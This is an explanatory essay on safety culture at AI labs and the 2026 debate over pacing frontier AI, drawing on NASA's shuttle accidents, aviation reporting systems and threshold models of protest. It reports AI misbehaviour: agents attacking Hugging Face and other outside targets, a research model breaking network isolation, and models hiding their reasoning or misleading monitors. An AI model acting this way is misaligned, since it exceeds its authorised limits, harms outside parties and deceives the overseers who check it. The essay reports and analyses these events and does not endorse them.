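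Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this next to impossible because everything moved so fast. Even an employee who can object without fear of retaliation can have no time to write the objection down before the next launch.

### Is this just hindsight?

Ignored warnings are much easier to find after a disaster, when a commission collects the organisation's memos, than in an organisation where nothing went wrong. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their cases for their unusually good records, and that the cases show how drift works rather than how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalized deviance in all five industries it covered, but researchers tend to look for normalized deviance where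 they expect to find it.

Nobody knows what share of organisations that relax a safety rule go on to have a serious accident. It could be one in three or one in 10,000. Every complicated machine has known faults, and taking it out of service for each one would mean never using it. NASA always stopped flying to fix problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it misjudged an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

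Safety rules should sometimes be relaxed. The NIH could point to what it had learned when it relaxed the DNA guidelines that followed Asilomar, so it would be strange to call that deviance. Mulloy, by contrast, issued his waivers while engineers were still arguing about how the shuttle's booster joint behaved.

AI companies also know far more about this danger than NASA did in 1985. They employ safety researchers, some of whom have read Vaughan. Barkett and colleagues concede this but argue that awareness does not help unless the organisation changes. NASA's later history supports them, since the agency lost a second shuttle after becoming the subject of the field's most famous case study.

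### Authority to stop a launch

Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff have the power to delay or stop a release, and that the managers who want to ship it be unable to override them. After the Challenger disaster, the presidential commission similarly recommended that NASA create a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency.

NASA created the office but did not give it the authority. Vaughan explains that each NASA centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director and got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Budget cuts later reduced their numbers, and successful missions seemed to justify the cuts. NASA flew 87 missions safely after resuming flights, but in 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had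 been hitting shuttles for years, and managers had come to regard the strikes as acceptable.

Vaughan worked on the staff of the board that investigated the Columbia accident. The board asked NASA to set up an independent technical authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs, and to change its culture. NASA responded by inviting contractors to submit proposals for analysing and repairing that culture. It gave them three weeks, over Christmas, and later extended the deadline by ten days.

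The remedy is hard to judge from this history because NASA never fully tried it between the two accidents. But the history suggests what to check at an AI company: who pays the safety team, who can dismiss its head, and whether the team can run its own tests. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has had the power to delay a launch since 2024. Outsiders can't tell how often it has used that power, or how often the prospect of a delay has changed managers' plans.

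Aviation provides better evidence that an outside authority can slow production. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA barred Boeing from increasing production of the aircraft for about 21 months, and no manager at Boeing could overrule it. However, the FAA had also approved the 737 MAX, and legal power is not much use to a regulator that relies on the company's own analysis.

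### Written answers to dissent

In 1978 and 1979, John Miller, who headed the booster branch at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, sent his superior two memos about the joint that later failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Leon Ray wrote both. The second called the position of Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, "completely unacceptable". The commission that investigated the accident found no reply to either memo. Barkett and colleagues want companies to record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to launch.

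American aviation has a version of this rule. When the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, makes a recommendation to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government must answer in writing within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. The FAA does sometimes refuse, but its reasons are public, so anyone can review them if another accident happens.

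There is more research on getting people to speak up in the cockpit. After several crashes in which junior crew members had noticed a problem but not pressed their concerns, airlines began training captains to listen and crews to challenge them. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training. Crews generally liked the training and learned from it, and they often behaved better in simulators. The studies could not show whether it prevented accidents, partly because airline accidents are rare.

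Answering objections in writing would take an AI company very little effort. It might have helped with the GPT-4o update, since somebody would have had to explain why the testers' unease did not matter. But managers could start answering every objection with a standard paragraph.

### Reporting without blame

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

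The FAA soon set up a system for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976, NASA took over collecting the reports. It removes names from the reports before sharing them, and the FAA generally does not punish someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

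The change suggests that people report more when the recipient can't punish them. It is much harder to show how many lives the reports have saved. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but airlines also got better engines, simulators and collision warnings. Because the reports are voluntary, they don't measure how common a problem is.

California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to tell the state about the worst safety incidents and to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers. The law falls short of the aviation system, which also collects reports of minor mistakes and shares the lessons across the industry.

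A shared reporting system might have been useful in 2026. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached outside organisations during tests, with the earliest case in April. If the companies had exchanged reports of such cases, OpenAI's staff might have taken the activity they saw in May more seriously. But Anthropic would first have had to notice the April case, and it did not disclose that case until after the attack on Hugging Face had become public.

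## What happens when insiders ask for a slower pace?

Someone who thinks their company is moving too fast has good reasons to keep quiet. Colleagues may think less of them, they may lose money, and one complaint probably won't change anything. In 2026, people at AI companies complained anyway, and by the end of November the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for limits on their industry.

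### Why doubts stay private

When nobody in a meeting objects to a launch date, each person may conclude that everyone else is comfortable with it. Psychologists call it **pluralistic ignorance** when most members of a group privately reject something but wrongly believe that the others accept it. In a 1993 paper, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student was. The students had little to go on except each other's behaviour.

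The economist Timur Kuran described a more deliberate silence, **preference falsification**, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). People misrepresent what they want because they expect trouble if they tell the truth. Kuran used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many dissidents. The governments had looked stable because people hid their opinions.

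AI companies have also given their staff financial reasons to keep quiet, such as the non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI used until May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign it when he left, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Those who signed were also forbidden to mention that the agreement existed, so outsiders couldn't tell a satisfied former employee from one who had signed. Unvested shares are a milder incentive, because employees with doubts gain more wealth each year they stay.

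People may also be silent because they are content with the pace. A lab could find out by anonymously asking its staff whether the pace is too fast and what share of their colleagues they think would say so. If 60% said yes but guessed that only 20% of their colleagues agreed, that would be pluralistic ignorance. No frontier lab seems to have published such a survey.

### A hundred people and one change of mind

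The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 why it is hard to predict whether a protest will spread. In his model, each person has a **threshold**, the number of others who must join before they will.

In a hypothetical group of 100 employees, everyone thinks their company should slow down, but each has a different threshold for signing a protest letter. One has a threshold of 0 and will sign alone. Another will sign once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. The first signature prompts the second, those two prompt the third, and eventually all 100 sign.

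Now suppose that the person with a threshold of 1 has just taken out a mortgage and wants to see two signatures first. The first person still signs, but nobody is willing to be second, so the letter has one signature. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51. To an outsider, the first company seems to be in revolt and the second seems to have one crank, although their employees hold the same opinion.

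More generally, let F(*x*) be the number of people with a threshold of *x* or less. Once a letter has *x* signatures, all of these people will sign it, bringing the total to F(*x*). The letter stops gaining signatures when F(*x*) = *x*. In the first group, F(*x*) is always one more than *x* until everyone has signed. In the second, F(1) is 1, so the letter stops at one signature. The number of people who protest is therefore poor evidence of how many agree with them.

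Nobody has measured the thresholds of AI lab employees, so the model's fit to AI labs is a conjecture. Its simplest version assumes that people see every signature and give each the same weight, but a researcher probably cares more about the signatures of two close friends than those of ten strangers in sales. An accident could also lower everyone's threshold at once, so a wave of protest afterward may have little to do with people copying each other.

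The clearest mass protest inside a frontier lab supported its chief executive. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter within days saying they might leave unless he returned. Many surely wanted him back, but they also risked losing a planned sale of their shares, and being among the last few dozen who hadn't signed must have been uncomfortable.

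### The protests of 2023 and 2024

Most signers of the March 2023 pause letter did not work at frontier labs, and no lab publicly agreed to the six-month pause. Elon Musk signed the letter the same year he started xAI.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Later that month he joined Anthropic, a rival lab, and the two companies kept competing.

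In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. They wanted companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against people who raise concerns about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to report those concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

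### From the July letter to Amodei's essay

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling on governments to pace frontier AI development. It asked for limits on the work, whereas the 2024 letter had mainly asked for permission to speak. It makes sense to ask a government rather than an employer, because an employer can always answer that its rivals would carry on.

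Fist, Khan and colleagues assessed the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They thought the evidence supported the claim of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but were less sure how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. If pacing became necessary, they would have the government define when automated research becomes dangerous, then give companies past that point incentives to move resources from their riskiest research into safety or into spreading existing AI. They were not certain that the benefits would outweigh the harm of clumsy regulation.

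OpenAI slowed down first, after its agents attacked Hugging Face that month. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this type of training, a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach*, OpenAI also introduced monitoring that added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

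Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, which makes his warning harder to dismiss than one from someone who gave up nothing. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Coxon's resignation made safety concerns mainstream.

Days later, on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Accelerationists tell similar stories to argue for speed, and Amodei agreed with them about the benefits. But he wanted to slow down because AI had begun to help build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents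 could hijack large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought slowing down might give an extra year or two to make AI safer.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each frontier company gives **embedded evaluators**, a team of outside assessors, permanent access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model.
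2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman agreed the same day that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too. Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed support, but the US and Chinese governments, whose support mattered most, did not. Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI.

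### A second pause and a withheld model

On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because an internal research model had broken through its network isolation. The company resumed on 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

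In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said it had cut frontier training off from the live internet. A model now had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also had its strongest models try to escape, to check that the barriers still worked.

A company can hold back a model without slowing its research. Four days later, OpenAI published figures for GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model, so development had gone well beyond the model it withheld.

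### A limit based on prediction

Those figures came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who proposed on 22 November that labs agree on common limits. He wanted to base them partly on **perplexity**, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next, averages these logarithms and reverses the sign, so lower scores are better.

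Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists some of the scores, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right fragment a probability of about 37%. At about 0.76, or roughly 47%, a model began to answer open questions in mathematics that people had worked on for years. Pachocki expected new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but did not know what they would be.

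Under his proposal, labs would promise not to go past an agreed score until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone could be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

Perplexity would have been a poor measure of the pace of AI progress for much of the recent past. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although almost three years of progress separated them. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, which the score doesn't capture. Pachocki wanted other measurements alongside it. But Microsoft's AI chief objected that different labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki also did not name a first limit or a date.

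Publishing the scores was still a concession, because it showed competitors where OpenAI stood. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing rivals' progress can make teams less careful. OpenAI was betting that publication would help labs reach an agreement before it helped them race.

### What worried employees told Axios

On 24 November, Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They described unreleased models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. According to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, some thought the companies could fix this, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Some feared that the companies' leaders would put profit before safety.

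The views of two dozen mostly unnamed people can't show what thousands of employees think. But the two dozen disagreed about the remedy, so they were probably not repeating a company line. Worried employees who read the report also learned that others were worried. If some had kept quiet because they wrongly thought few colleagues shared their concern, this should have made it easier for them to speak up.

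An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a good answer to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), which argued that companies should keep developing AI at the same pace and slow only its release, much as drug companies test a compound before selling it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, which a drug compound can't do by itself.

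### The statements of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. The company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment, meaning how well it acts on human intentions. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

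Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continued.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would cut a three-month lead by about half if rivals kept going. But OpenAI also lost time that autumn, so the delay probably set Anthropic back by less than that.

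The most original measure was a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic would not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but safety and security work could go ahead. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models and to let a government agency extend it.

A fixed wait slows AI development by a larger proportion when AI improves faster. If each new model helps build the next and a generation takes 120 days, adding 14 days slows the cycle by about 10%, and adding 60 to 90 days slows it by 33% to 43%. If AI shortened a generation to 30 days, the 14-day wait would slow the cycle by about a third, and the 60- to 90-day wait by 67% to 75%. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however fast the models became. These figures overstate the effect, because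 the previous model could keep working on its successor during the wait. A 14-day wait is far too short to stop a rapid loop of self-improvement, and Amodei called it a first step.

He also proposed that the law include mandatory risk assessments, testing by the government or licensed outsiders, embedded evaluators, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. It would let the authorities block the training or use of a model that failed those standards.

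Later that day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement of their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve, but a developer would also have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

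They gave no number for the first limit and did not say who would enforce it. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference between the two plans is that OpenAI wants an agreement among labs, while Amodei wants a law. Amodei has the better argument, because an agreement among competitors lasts only as long as each of them wants to keep it.

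Altman and Brockman also complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. Companies can therefore resemble Granovetter's employees, each willing to slow down once enough others have.

### Were they frightened by what had happened?

Alarm explains OpenAI's pauses well. Both followed specific failures, the second immediately, and a company has little reason to stop its best models for 11 days if it thinks nothing is wrong. Alarm explains Anthropic's delay less directly. Anthropic's own models had reached outside organisations during tests, but Amodei denied that an incident was behind the delay. The company had also decided on the delay before METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

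But a frightened company could fix its own security quietly without calling for limits on the whole industry, so something else may have changed, perhaps what people at the labs could say without embarrassment. The commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the labs had begun to shift in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Altman, who once seemed comfortable with fast progress, wrote on 30 November that he loved technological acceleration but loved people more.

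The order of events looks like one of Granovetter's cascades, in which a letter made a resignation easier and the resignation made an essay easier. But the order could be much the same if everyone had reacted separately to the same incidents. Altman said in September that pacing had already been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks, which suggests that he wasn't just following Amodei. Employees' private messages from the spring would be better evidence. If many employees already wanted to slow down but said so only in private, then what changed was their willingness to say it publicly.

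### Was it public relations?

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its latest AI model, and the shares rose 15.9% in a day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that warnings from AI companies keep coinciding with product launches and fundraising. It reports that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, listing it among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its share sale. After the sale, the delay was presented as an example of responsible leadership.

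This is a fair criticism of the presentation, but the disclosure also makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences. The blog's author accepts that something probably moved. The disclosure also makes the rise in the share price hard to interpret, because investors could have known about the delay for a month. A stock index provider was also adding Anthropic that day, so some funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay.

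How much Anthropic sacrificed is less certain. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and two more models ten days before the share listing, though it held back the general release of some newer models until it could better detect misuse. Outsiders never saw the original date for pretraining and may not see the new one. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on the next stage anyway. Another comment pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety. Moving those researchers is more persuasive evidence of a real sacrifice, since they are scarce.

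Anthropic attracts employees and customers partly through its reputation for caution, so acting cautiously can help it commercially even when its leaders are sincere. The pauses at OpenAI are harder to explain as advertising, because the company had to admit that its models had broken out of their restrictions.

### Would the rules shut out rivals?

**Regulatory capture** occurs when a company bends regulation to serve its own interests. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing it through fear-mongering. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought the accusation was convenient for accelerationists and that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern.

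Sincere people can still propose rules that benefit themselves. Government tests and embedded evaluators cost a rich company relatively little, but a new lab trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for them with far less money. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, also objected that Amodei had not said how to control the officials who would hold the off switch. This is a serious omission, and accelerationists have long worried about central control.

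The waiting period doesn't fit the accusation well. It would fall hardest on the company that had the most capable model and used it most in research, which in late 2026 could well have been Anthropic. A company that was behind would wait less often, or not at all, and could use those months to catch up.

Anthropic's lobbying suggests that the company was looking more for regulation it could easily live with than for a way to keep rivals out. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Two days after the full text emerged, an Anthropic policy lead said that the company would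 revise that part, and Amodei's November essay said that states should be free to go further in most areas. A bill this weak would do little to keep rivals out.

Amodei openly wants to hold back his Chinese rivals. He supports restricting sales of advanced chips to them and strengthening protections against copying American models, because he thinks a slowdown would be dangerous if it let China overtake. But Chinese officials are unlikely to see these measures as neutral safety policy, and his third step needs their cooperation.

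### Who kept going, and who can check

Company leaders can publicly support a slowdown without slowing their own releases. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports, although Hassabis had backed Amodei's September essay. By the end of November, Google had announced nothing comparable to OpenAI's pauses or Anthropic's delay. It may have delayed work without saying so, and the new releases don't prove that it skipped any precautions.

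Some critics think even the companies that slowed down did far too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He did not say what evidence would convince him.

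Embedded evaluators could settle some of these arguments. They could use Anthropic's computing records to see when pretraining really started, and check whether anyone used a new model for forbidden research during the 14 days. But if they can see only what the company selects, they can't do much more than a journalist with good sources. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the labs have trade secrets to protect.

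A law could require more, and the November elections made one more likely. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump could veto a strong bill, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

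Wiblin thinks legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies might get that much support. Such a law would be modest compared with a mandatory waiting period, but it would make speaking up safer, which matters most for people who would sign a letter if they didn't have to be the first or second to do so.
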